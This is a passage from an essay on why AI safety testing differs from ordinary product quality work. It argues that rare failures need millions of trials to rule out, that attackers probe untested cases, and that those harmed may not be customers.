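Safety work is most like product quality work when faults are common, visible and quick to report. When a chatbot invents a legal case or a coding agent breaks a program, the user often notices the same day and complains. The developer can then look for the cause, change the training and see whether the complaints stop. This is much like a Toyota worker stopping the line. Catching the fault early can save time because the developer would have had to deal with it eventually.

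Rare or hidden harms are different. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that most AI research tries to improve average performance, while safety research has to limit the worst outcomes, including those an attacker causes. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of tests may be excellent on average but still unacceptable because of what it does in the remaining 0.1%.

Testing for rare failures also takes many trials. If a model fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in n test conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. Even after passing those tests, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have almost 100 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers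 look for situations the testers did not think of.

Preventing such failures is unlikely to save the developer much time. A developer that would not have noticed a rare danger would not have spent any time fixing it, so preventing it is nearly all extra work, as in the 100-fault project with poor final testing.

The people harmed may also not be customers. A driver whose new car leaks will take it back to the dealer, but the victim of a cyberattack planned with an AI model may never have used the model, and so may have no subscription to cancel.
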